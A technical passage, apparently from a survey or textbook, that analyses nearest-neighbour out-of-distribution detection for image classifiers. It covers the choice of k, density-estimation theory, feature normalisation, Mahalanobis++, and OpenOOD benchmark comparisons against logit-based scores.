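The name "KNN" covers several scores. Kuan and Mueller use the average cosine distance to the nearest $K$ features. For unit vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures select the same neighbours. *Catalyst* (2026) describes Sun and colleagues' score as an average Euclidean distance between unscaled features, but their algorithm scales the features and does not average the distances.

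The average and the $k$-th distance can rank images differently. Suppose one image has neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and another has all three at 0.5. With $k = 3$, the first image has the larger $k$-th distance (0.7 compared with 0.5) but the smaller average (0.4 compared with 0.5). Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on ImageNet, choosing the best $k$ for each, and found similar average performance over four OOD sets. They preferred the $k$-th distance because it has a stronger theoretical interpretation.

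### Choosing k

A small $k$ makes the score sensitive to stray features in the bank. With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled or unusual training image far from the rest can make any OOD image near it look in-distribution. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), which uses neighbour distances to detect AI-generated images, reports this problem, with poor accuracy at $k = 1$ and stable accuracy from 10 to 50. When Bergman and colleagues suspected anomalies in their training data, they removed the half of the images with the largest neighbour distances.

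A large $k$ has the opposite problem. If the training set contains only 40 images of a rare breed and $k$ is 50, the 50th neighbour of any image of that breed must come from another group. The detector may then flag ordinary members of the breed.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose a different one for each ID dataset.

| ID data | Training images | Images per class | Chosen $k$ | $k$ as a share of one class |
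|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | about 1,200 | 1,000 | about 80% |

The last column shows that the term "nearest neighbour" can be loose. On ImageNet, even if an image's nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, the 1,000th is one of that class's more distant members. The score is then more like a measure of the distance across the whole class than of the spacing between individual images.

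They chose $k$ using the validation method from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which tunes settings on outliers that are separate from the test sets. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) lists typical validation images of this kind, including random noise, the average of two training images, and training images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. The threshold needs no OOD data, but the choice of $k$ relies on a substitute for it. In the ImageNet experiments, the value chosen this way was also the best on the real OOD sets.

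Other studies settled on much smaller values. Bergman and colleagues usually got the best results with two neighbours, and *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) with ten, for an object detector. Kuan and Mueller used $K = 10$ and described performance as quite stable for values from 5 to 100. The AUROC of their Swin transformers changed by less than half a point on every pair of datasets, but on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, AUROC fell from 80.86% at $K = 5$ to 76.89% at $K = 100$.

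This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' choice of 200 for CIFAR-100. But the networks and OOD sets differ, and an average over $K$ neighbours includes closer points than the $K$-th neighbour alone. The studies don't isolate the effect of any of these differences.

The search can also become large when it includes the choice of layer. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) combined five values of $k$ with every candidate layer, which gave between 210 and 695 versions of KNN per network. It warns that conclusions about OOD detection can be highly sensitive to such settings. A report of a KNN result therefore needs to state $k$, the layer and the data used to choose them.

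### An example on a circle

When features are two-dimensional, the unit sphere is a circle, and an angle fully describes each stored feature. In this example, the bank has class A features at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and class B features at 90, 100 and 110 degrees. The final layer has no constants, and its weight vectors have length 1 and point to 10 degrees for A and 100 degrees for B. The example uses $k = 2$.

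A test feature of length 10 at 15 degrees lies 5 degrees from the stored features at 10 and 20 degrees. Its second-neighbour distance is $2\sin(2.5°) = 0.09$. Its logit for A is its length times the cosine of its angle to the weight vector, $10\cos(5°) = 9.96$.

A feature at 315 degrees with length 20 is far from everything in the bank. Its nearest stored feature is at 0 degrees, 45 degrees away, and its second nearest is at 10 degrees, 55 degrees away, which gives a distance of $2\sin(27.5°) = 0.92$. But its logit for A is $20\cos(55°) = 11.5$, higher than that of the familiar feature, because its length outweighs its poor alignment with A.

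| Test feature | Second-neighbour distance | Logit for A | Logit for B | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees, length 10 | 0.09 | 9.96 | 0.87 | 9.96 |
| 315 degrees, length 20 | 0.92 | 11.5 | −16.4 | 11.5 |
| 15 degrees, length 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

A threshold can be set from the same distance computed for each bank feature, leaving that feature out of its own search. The largest of these distances is 0.35, for the features at the ends of each group. With a threshold just above 0.35, the detector accepts the feature at 15 degrees and flags the one at 315 degrees. MaxLogit ranks them the other way round, so no threshold on it can accept the familiar feature and flag the strange one. Energy gives nearly the same values as MaxLogit here and fails in the same way. MSP is almost 1 for both, and slightly higher for the strange feature.

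In this case, the final layer's output still contains the information, but MaxLogit discards it by keeping only the top logit. The two weight vectors point in different directions, so the two logits together determine the two-dimensional feature completely, and a B logit of −16.4 is far from anything in the bank's directions.

The last row shows a case where MaxLogit does better. Suppose an OOD image produces a feature at 15 degrees with length 1, while ID features usually have lengths near 10. Its low MaxLogit identifies it as OOD, but its direction is typical of ID features, so the scaled distance is still 0.09 and the nearest-neighbour detector accepts it.

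### Distance as an estimate of density

The $k$-th neighbour distance can also be used to estimate the density of ID features around a point. A ball around $u$ that just reaches its $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ stored features, so it should hold about $k/n$ of the ID probability. If the density is nearly constant inside the ball, that probability is also roughly the density times the size of the region.

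A feature with $m$ entries has only $m-1$ directions in which to move once its length is fixed at 1. A small region of radius $r$ on the sphere therefore has a size of about $c\,r^{m-1}$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on $m$. Setting $k/n$ equal to density times size gives

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(u) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(u)^{m-1}}.$$

On the circle, $m = 2$ and the region is an arc of length about $2r$, so $c = 2$. With six stored features, the estimate at 15 degrees is 2/(2 × 6 × 0.087), or about 1.9 per radian. At 315 degrees it is 2/(2 × 6 × 0.92), or about 0.18.

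For a given bank and $k$, only the distance $r_k$ changes from one test image to the next, so ranking images by estimated density gives the same order as ranking them by negative distance. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses $k-1$ in place of $k$, which makes the estimate unbiased where the density is constant inside the ball. This multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it does not change the order.

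### Theorem 6.1 and what it assumes

Sun and colleagues use this estimate to argue that their detector makes the best possible decision. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs is OOD, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of ID and OOD features. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with feature $u$ is ID is

$$p(\text{ID} \mid u) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(u)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(u) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(u)}.$$

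An ideal detector accepts the input if this probability is at least some chosen level $\beta$. But $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, so Sun and colleagues assume a shape for it. They give OOD features a constant density $\hat c_0$ wherever the estimated ID density is below a cut-off $T$, and zero density elsewhere, with

$$T = \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Theorem 6.1 states that, if the detector's threshold is

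$$\lambda = -\left(\frac{k}{c\,n\,T}\right)^{1/(m-1)},$$

then $-r_k(u) \geq \lambda$ holds exactly when the estimated probability of being ID is at least $\beta$.

The proof uses the density formula, by which $-r_k(u) \geq \lambda$ is equivalent to $\hat p_{\text{in}}(u) \geq T$. If the estimated density is at least $T$, the assumed OOD density is zero, so the estimated probability of being ID is 1 and the ideal rule accepts. If it is below $T$, the OOD density is $\hat c_0$, and Bayes' rule gives a probability below $\beta$, so the ideal rule rejects. When half of all inputs are OOD and $\beta$ is one half, $T$ equals $\hat c_0$, and the detector accepts an input if the estimated density of ID features there is at least that of OOD features.

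Sun and colleagues use the same $T$ in the assumed OOD density and in the detector's threshold, and say that it is "chosen to satisfy the theorem". The two values need not match, though. The equivalence would still hold with the same $\lambda$ if OOD features began to appear at a higher ID density than $T$, and with a different $\lambda$ if they appeared only below a lower cut-off. In practice, nobody computes $\lambda$ from this formula, since $\varepsilon$ and $\hat c_0$ are unknown.

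The argument depends mostly on the assumption that OOD features are spread evenly over the low-density regions. This rules out the hardest case, in which an OOD image's features lie among the ID features. A photograph of a wolf may have nearly the same features as the huskies in the training set, and no cut-off on ID density can separate it from them. Easier OOD images can also have features close to the ID ones. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun and colleagues tested, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 27.97% of SVHN house numbers as ID at the usual threshold.

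Real OOD images may cluster within the low-density regions. If most of them fall in one moderately sparse area, the ideal rule would be stricter there than in equally sparse areas where OOD images are rare. Sun and colleagues assumed an even spread because they had no prior knowledge of OOD data. That assumption is a reasonable starting point, but the detector is optimal only for OOD data that fits it.

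### How accurate the density estimate is

Theorem 6.1 connects the detector to an estimated probability. To connect it to the true one, Sun and colleagues cite Zhao and Lai for an expected error that shrinks with

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/(m-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}.$$

The first term reflects the size of the ball, since a larger ball averages the density over a wider area. The second reflects chance variation in how many features fall inside it. For ImageNet, with $k = 1{,}000$, $n = 1.2$ million and $m = 2{,}048$, the first term is $(1/1200)^{1/2047}$, or about 0.997, and the second is about 0.03.

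A first term of 0.997 means that more data barely improves the bound. It doesn't mean an error of 99.7%, because the bound also contains an unknown constant. With ten times as many images and the same $k$, the first term would still be 0.995, and halving it from 0.997 would take a bank of about $10^{622}$ images. For CIFAR-10, with 512 feature entries and $k = 50$, the term is 0.987, so the guarantee is almost uninformative there too.

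The density estimate can't be taken literally. Its formula raises the distance to the power 2,047, so increasing the distance by 1% divides the estimated density by about 700 million.

A possible defence is that the features don't fill all 2,048 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it, which can be far smaller than the number of entries in each vector. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated it at 19 for a 512-entry ResNet representation. For the ImageNet images themselves, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports estimates of 26 to 43.

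If the exponent were 1/19 instead of 1/2047, the first term for ImageNet would be 0.69, and with 1/43 it would be 0.85. The guarantee would be clearly better but still weak, since even with 19 dimensions, reducing the term to 0.1 would take $10^{22}$ images. The proof would also need reworking, because it uses the full dimension of the sphere. *Kernel Integrated R²* (2026) offers some precedent. It proves that the error of a different nearest-neighbour estimator, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, shrinks at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension.

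Zhao and Lai's theorem bounds the error averaged over the region where ID data occur and requires the density there to stay above some positive minimum, but OOD features often lie outside that region or in its sparse edges. For distributions whose density fades gradually to zero, Zhao and Lai show that the estimate is poor in the tails, because the ball must be very large to contain $k$ neighbours. Sun and colleagues also state the rate in a form that implies the error shrinks faster than the expression above. Zhao and Lai prove only that it shrinks at least as fast, and their lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method can beat the rate achieved by the best choice of $k$.

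But a detector can work without accurate densities, as long as OOD features tend to have larger distances than ID features. At 315 degrees on the circle, the estimated density was 0.18 per radian. Six features spread evenly around the circle would have a density of 0.16, so the estimate for this empty stretch is slightly above average. The feature there is still easy to flag, because its distance is more than ten times that of the feature at 15 degrees.

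## Why the features are scaled to unit length

The Euclidean distance between two features depends on their lengths as well as on the angle between them. For features $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \left(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert b\rVert\right)^2 + 2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term comes from the difference in length. The second comes from the angle, but the two lengths multiply it. Dividing each feature by its own length makes both lengths 1, which removes the first term and leaves

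$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta.$$

The KNN score therefore compares only directions, and the nearest neighbour is the stored feature with the highest cosine similarity, $\cos\theta$.

An invented example shows what can go wrong without scaling. An ID image has a long feature that points in almost the same direction as its nearest stored feature, while an OOD image has a short feature that points in quite a different direction from its own nearest stored feature.

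| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the test feature | 30 | 4 |
| Length of the stored feature | 20 | 8 |
| Angle between them | 10° | 60° |
| Squared distance due to length | 100 | 16 |
| Squared distance due to angle | 18.2 | 32 |
| Distance before scaling | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Distance after scaling | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Before scaling, the OOD image looks closer to the training data than the ID image does. Most of the ID image's distance comes from a difference in length, not direction. But the OOD image would still look closer if each image's feature had the same length as its nearest training feature. Two features of length 30 separated by 10 degrees, as in the ID case, are 5.2 apart, while two of length 4 separated by 60 degrees, as in the OOD case, are only 4 apart. After scaling, the OOD image is almost six times as far from the training data as the ID image.

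### How much scaling matters for KNN

Sun and colleagues compared the detector with and without scaling on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%, so the unscaled detector must have accepted about 99.5% of the OOD images. At this threshold it did worse than random scores, which would accept 95%. This would happen if OOD features tended to lie closer to the bank than ID features.

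They explain that ID features on this network were longer than OOD features, which made the distances between ID features large. After scaling, ID images had smaller distances than OOD images, as the method requires.

The size of the gain from scaling may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Sun and colleagues compared scaled and unscaled features only on a network trained with a contrastive loss. That loss compares images by cosine similarity, so it trains the directions of the feature vectors and has little direct effect on their lengths.

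A detector based on principal component analysis has a similar problem. It finds the main directions in which training features vary and measures how much of a test feature lies outside them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that ID features are typically farther from the training mean than OOD features, which inflates this leftover part for ID images. Dividing the leftover part by the feature's length improved detection.

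### Why ID features might be longer

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) explain feature length as a hidden form of classifier confidence. They measure length as the sum of the absolute values of a feature's entries. In a ReLU network the entries are never negative, so the length is simply their sum.

Replacing every weight in the final layer with +1 or −1, according to its sign, gives a cruder classifier. If the signs for one class are (+1, +1, −1, −1) and an image has the feature (3, 2, 0, 0), the crude logit is 3 + 2 = 5. This equals the sum of the feature's entries because the nonzero entries are exactly those with positive weights. Park and colleagues argue that training produces this alignment on ID images, so that the feature's length, measured as the sum of its entries, becomes the largest logit of the crude classifier.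 If OOD images get lower confidence, they should also have shorter features.

But that last step requires the same alignment on OOD images, where training doesn't enforce it. An OOD image can activate the network strongly without resembling any class. For example, suppose a second class has signs (−1, −1, +1, +1) and an OOD image has the feature (10, 10, 10, 10). Both crude logits are 0, even though the entries add up to 40.

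The length of the feature vector, used alone as a detection score, had an average AUROC of 92.40% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 but only 57.99% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The ImageNet result is surprisingly weak given the difference in length that Sun and colleagues found on the same kind of network.

The two papers measure length differently, which may explain part of the gap. The features (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both sum to 4, but their Euclidean lengths are 4 and 2. Park and colleagues found fewer active entries on ID images, and a feature concentrated in fewer entries has a greater Euclidean length for the same sum.

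The negative-aware norm, an improved score, divides the sum by the number of active entries. It raised AUROC on ImageNet from 57.99% to 92.32%. Since scaling a feature doesn't change which entries are zero, most of that improvement comes from information that is also available to a direction-based detector.

### OOD features are not always shorter

*DAVIS* (2026) still reports larger activations for ID images across most feature dimensions. But Müller and Hein tested a range of ImageNet networks, with and without pretraining on a larger dataset, and found that natural OOD images from NINCO often had longer features than ImageNet images. Synthetic noise and plain-coloured images tended to have short features. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier findings relied mostly on simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

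*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also notes that unrecognisable images can activate a network strongly. Its method therefore chooses the block of layers whose activations differ most in size between training images and artificial OOD images made from them, rather than assuming that the last layers give the best signal.

If OOD features are longer, the argument from Sun and colleagues no longer applies directly, because greater length would usually increase the distance of OOD images too. Lengths can still cause trouble if they vary among ID images, as Müller and Hein found on the SwinV2-B transformer from the previous section. Its average feature length differed between classes, and lengths also varied within classes, with long-tailed distributions.

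Architecture alone doesn't determine how much feature lengths vary. Four transformers with the same ViT-B/16 architecture had very different length distributions. Only one, trained with augmentation and regularisation settings called augreg, had nearly constant lengths. Another, augreg2, was fine-tuned from the same starting weights with different settings, and its lengths varied strongly.

### Mahalanobis++

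On the SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis detector gave short features ID-like scores and long features OOD-like scores, whether the images were ID or OOD. To test the effect of length directly, Müller and Hein multiplied every OOD feature by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The detector flagged every OOD image when the constant was two and none when it was about one half. It also flagged none when the constant was zero, which turned every OOD feature into the zero vector.

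In high dimensions, an ordinary ID feature is far from its class mean. When the covariance matrix is computed from the training features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance between those features and their own class means equals the number of feature entries, which is 1,024 here. If the zero vector's squared distance to any class mean is below 1,024, the detector scores it as more typical than many real ID images.

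Feature length also explains some failures on simple images. A black image produces little activation and therefore a short feature, so the detector may accept the image as in-distribution. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 types of simple synthetic image and counted a failure when FPR95 was 10% or more. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed on 5 types with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained ViT.

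Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every training feature to unit length before computing the class means and shared covariance, then scales each test feature the same way. It had no failures on the three networks. It cut the SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% and improved results on most of the 44 networks they tested.

Scaling also made the false alarms less concentrated in particular classes. At the usual threshold, which rejects 5% of ID images, the ordinary detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ rejected images from 728. If the fit were equally good for every class, the rejected images should come from nearly all of them, so the fit was better but still uneven.

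The augreg ViT was an exception. Its feature lengths already varied little and had no visible relation to its Mahalanobis scores, so scaling had little to correct. On NINCO, scaling raised its FPR95 from 31.3% to 35.7%.

The evidence from Mahalanobis++ applies only partly to KNN. Scaling helps the Mahalanobis detector fit one covariance matrix to all classes, but KNN doesn't use a covariance matrix. KNN benefits only because scaling keeps feature length from affecting the distances.

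### Scaling by degrees

Unit length is one point on a continuous range. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}.$$

Dividing a feature $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the feature unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length. With $\beta = 0.5$, lengths of 100 and 25 become 10 and 5, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 2. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length.

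Across 12 ImageNet transformers and five OOD sets, the Mahalanobis detector had an average FPR95 of 37.2% with unscaled features and 36.0% with unit-length ones. Choosing $\beta$ separately for each network, using only ID data, reduced it to 35.3%. Some networks changed more than the average, in both directions. Scaling to unit length lowered FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8% for a CLIP network with additional pretraining, but raised it from 35.7% to 38.7% for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The chosen $\beta$ gave 35.8% for that ViT.

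The best $\beta$ also depended on the OOD dataset and was sometimes negative, so full scaling is a reasonable default for this detector but not always the best setting. Janiak and colleagues didn't test partial scaling with KNN.

### What scaling throws away

*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) writes the MaxLogit score as

$$\max_c \; \left(\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos(w_c,z) + b_c\right).$$

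If the constants $b_c$ are zero, doubling a feature's length doubles every logit. For example, logits of 6, 1 and 0 become 12, 2 and 0. MaxLogit rises from 6 to 12 and energy from 6.01 to 12.00, so the longer feature scores as far more ID-like on both. MSP rises only from 0.991 to 0.99995. The KNN score stays the same because the features are scaled to unit length, which leaves only their direction.

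In the circle example, using feature length helped MaxLogit correctly classify a short feature with a familiar direction, but caused it to misclassify a long feature with an unfamiliar direction. On real networks, whether length helps overall depends on how well it separates ID from OOD images.

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two parts of MaxLogit separately on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They scored images by the largest cosine between the feature vector and a class weight vector, by feature length alone, and by MaxLogit itself. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over six OOD sets. A linear classifier is the usual final layer, while a cosine classifier ignores feature length when it computes class scores during training. Focal loss gives more weight to hard training images, and center loss pulls features towards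 their class mean.

| Classifier and loss | Cosine alone | Length alone | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 |
| Linear, focal | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 |
| Linear, center | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 84.14 | 76.39 | 82.53 |
| Cosine, focal | 90.90 | 69.85 | 83.41 |
| Cosine, center | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.62 |

On the ordinary network in the first row, length was a weak signal, and MaxLogit did slightly worse than the cosine alone. A weighted sum of cosine and length reached 82.34%, about half a point better than the cosine. With focal loss and a linear classifier, length alone was worse than chance, so OOD features tended to be longer than ID ones. In the last row, length was by far the better signal, and a detector that used only the cosine would have lost more than 12 points.

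Zhang and Xiang suggest why feature length is less useful with a linear classifier. A network can reduce its training loss by lengthening the features of easy images instead of improving on hard ones, so length partly separates easy ID images from hard ID images. A cosine classifier prevents this because it ignores feature length.

Two other methods rely on the same idea and scale features during training. *T2FNorm* (2024) uses the unscaled features for detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that scaling during training frees the features' lengths from constraints that the usual loss imposes.

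MaxLogit and energy have an advantage over KNN when OOD features are short but point in familiar directions, especially on networks whose training made length informative. They are at a disadvantage when natural OOD images produce long features. They may also flag ordinary members of an ID class whose features are short, because that class gets low logits unless its weight vector or bias term compensates.

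The cosine in these experiments compares a feature with class weight vectors, whereas KNN compares it with stored features, so discarding length may affect KNN differently. A feature's direction can also preserve some of the information in its length. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fitted a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability density, to a classifier's features. Scaling the features to unit length strongly improved the flow's detection of far-OOD images. The scaled features with the highest likelihood under the flow also tended to be the ones that had been longest before scaling.

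## Which score wins on which datasets

The detectors in OpenOOD v1.5 can be compared directly because Zhang and colleagues ran every post-hoc detector on the same trained networks. The table gives AUROC in percent for KNN, the three plain logit scores (MSP, MaxLogit and energy) and ASH, averaged over the OOD sets in each group.

| ID data | OOD group | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
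| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.64 | 88.03 | 87.52 | 87.58 | 75.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.96 | 90.73 | 91.10 | 91.21 | 78.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.18 | 80.27 | 81.05 | 80.91 | 78.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.40 | 77.76 | 79.67 | 79.77 | 80.58 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 81.57 | 83.34 | 82.90 | 82.50 | 82.38 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 93.16 | 90.13 | 91.11 | 90.86 | 93.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 71.10 | 76.02 | 76.46 | 75.89 | 78.17 |
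| ImageNet-1K | far | 90.18 | 85.23 | 89.57 | 89.47 | 95.74 |

On far-OOD images, KNN beat all three plain logit scores on every benchmark. It led the best of them by roughly two points on the three smaller benchmarks and by 0.61 points on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images, it led only on CIFAR-10, by 2.61 points. It trailed the best plain logit score by 0.87 points on CIFAR-100, 1.77 on ImageNet-200 and 5.36 on ImageNet-1K.

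Most of these gaps are larger than the variation between training runs. Over three runs, KNN's AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, KNN tied with MSP but was clearly below MaxLogit. KNN's far-OOD lead on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because the energy score's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.92 points there. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single network, and a lead of 0.61 points could easily disappear on another one.

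ASH had the highest AUROC of all the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, 7 points above KNN on near-OOD images and more than 5 points above on far-OOD images. But on CIFAR-10 it was about 12 points below even the weakest plain logit score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation. This may have led researchers to design detectors around one kind of dataset, but it can't explain the differences in this table, because all the results come from one protocol.

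The names "near" and "far" don't always match how hard the images are to detect. On CIFAR-100, the plain logit scores did worse on the far-OOD sets than on the near-OOD ones. MSP, for example, had an AUROC of 77.76% on far-OOD images and 80.27% on near-OOD images. KNN did better on the far-OOD sets, as expected.

OpenOOD's version of FPR95, which counts wrongly flagged ID images, makes some of the gaps look much wider. In the supplement to *RankOOD* (2026), which proposes a new training method, KNN flagged 34% of ID images on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, MSP 48% and energy 61%. Energy's figure had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between training runs, compared with 0.4 for KNN. On CIFAR-100, KNN had the highest rate at 61%, compared with 55% for MSP and 56% for energy.

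The same supplement includes two newer logit scores, GEN and ExCeL. ExCeL combines the top logit with information from the others. GEN slightly extended the logit scores' near-OOD lead over KNN, with 81.31% on CIFAR-100 and 83.68% on ImageNet-200. ExCeL came close to KNN on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, at 82.04%, but was more than a point behind on ImageNet-200's. Neither matched KNN on CIFAR-10.

### Results for each OOD set

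Group averages hide large differences between OOD sets, so the next table gives the AUROC for each set. The figures are again from the *RankOOD* supplement, which labels ImageNet-200 as TinyImageNet. The last column is KNN's AUROC minus that of the best plain logit score.

| ID data | OOD set | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | KNN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.73 | 87.19 | 86.31 | 86.36 | +2.54 |
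| | Tiny ImageNet | 91.56 | 88.87 | 88.72 | 88.80 | +2.69 |
| | MNIST | 94.26 | 92.63 | 94.15 | 94.32 | −0.06 |
| | SVHN | 92.67 | 91.46 | 91.69 | 91.79 | +0.88 |
| | Textures | 93.16 | 89.89 | 89.41 | 89.47 | +3.27 |
| | Places365 | 91.77 | 88.92 | 89.14 | 89.25 | +2.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.02 | 78.47 | 79.21 | 79.05 | −2.19 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 83.34 | 82.07 | 82.90 | 82.76 | +0.44 |
| | MNIST | 82.36 | 76.08 | 78.91 | 79.18 | +3.18 |
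| | SVHN | 84.15 | 78.42 | 81.65 | 82.03 | +2.12 |
| | Textures | 83.66 | 77.32 | 78.39 | 78.35 | +5.27 |
| | Places365 | 79.43 | 79.22 | 79.75 | 79.52 | −0.32 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 77.03 | 80.38 | 80.15 | 79.83 | −3.35 |
| | NINCO | 86.10 | 86.29 | 85.65 | 85.17 | −0.19 |
| | iNaturalist | 93.99 | 92.80 | 93.12 | 92.55 | +0.87 |
| | Textures | 95.29 | 88.36 | 90.60 | 90.79 | +4.50 |
| | OpenImage-O | 90.19 | 89.24 | 89.62 | 89.23 | +0.57 |

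KNN beat all three plain logit scores in 12 of the 17 tests and lost by more than a point in only two: CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier, and SSB-hard images given to an ImageNet-200 classifier. These two tests account for KNN's near-OOD deficits on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 benchmarks, since KNN roughly matched or beat the logit scores on the other near-OOD set in each (Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100 and NINCO for ImageNet-200).

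The averages also depend on how the datasets are weighted. OpenOOD gives SSB-hard and NINCO equal weight, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images. If they were weighted by size, KNN would trail MSP on near-OOD detection for ImageNet-200 by about 3.0 points instead of about 1.8.

On each of the three benchmarks, KNN's lead was largest on Textures. Without that set, KNN would still be ahead on all three, but its average far-OOD lead would shrink from 1.75 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, from 2.63 to 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.05 to 0.7 on ImageNet-200.

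Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, found much the same on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 with eight OOD sets. KNN's AUROC was higher than energy's by 5.3 points on Textures (84.7% against 79.4%), 2.3 on SVHN, about 1.5 on the scene datasets LSUN and iSUN, and 0.9 on Tiny ImageNet. The two scores were level on Places365 and MNIST, and KNN scored lower on CIFAR-10 (77.1% against 79.2%).

This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the network was one of OpenOOD's own. Even so, KNN's AUROC on MNIST was 73.0%, more than nine points below the OpenOOD average. Training variation is far too small to explain this gap, so the two evaluations probably prepared the digit images differently, a kind of detail that can affect results more than the choice of score.

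*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) gives the OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K by dataset in its appendix. KNN's AUROC was 97.09% on Textures but only 62.57% on SSB-hard. KNN scored almost 15 points higher than MSP on Textures, but lower on iNaturalist (86.41% against 88.41%). Textures accounts for nearly all of KNN's five-point lead over MSP in the far-OOD average. Without it, both scores would average about 86.7%.

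The pattern seen on ResNets also appears on a small Swin transformer. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), KNN beat MSP in AUROC on only one of the five ImageNet-1K sets, again Textures.

### The ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues

In the paper that introduced the KNN detector, Sun and colleagues report that it beat energy on a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50, with an average FPR95 (here, the percentage of OOD images accepted as in-distribution) of 54.68% against 58.41%. Their table shows where that advantage comes from.

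| OOD set | KNN FPR95 | Energy FPR95 | MSP FPR95 | KNN AUROC | Energy AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.77 | 55.72 | 54.99 | 85.89 | 89.95 | 87.74 |
| SUN | 68.88 | 59.26 | 70.83 | 80.08 | 85.89 | 80.86 |
| Places | 78.15 | 64.92 | 73.99 | 74.10 | 82.86 | 79.76 |
| Textures | 10.90 | 53.72 | 68.00 | 97.42 | 85.99 | 79.61 |
| Average | 54.68 | 58.41 | 66.95 | 84.37 | 86.17 | 81.99 |

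KNN lost to energy on iNaturalist and on both scene collections, SUN and Places. It won the average only because it accepted 10.90% of the Textures images and energy accepted 53.72%. Over the other three sets, KNN's average FPR95 was 68.9% and energy's was 60.0%. (The four KNN figures actually average 54.43%, so the printed 54.68% is probably a small slip, but it doesn't affect the comparison.)

KNN had the lower average FPR95, but energy had the higher average AUROC. On Textures, KNN beat energy by 43 points in FPR95 but by only 11 in AUROC, which was not enough to outweigh its AUROC losses on the other three datasets. A user who expects close-up photographs of surfaces would do much better with KNN, while one who expects unfamiliar scenes would do better with energy.

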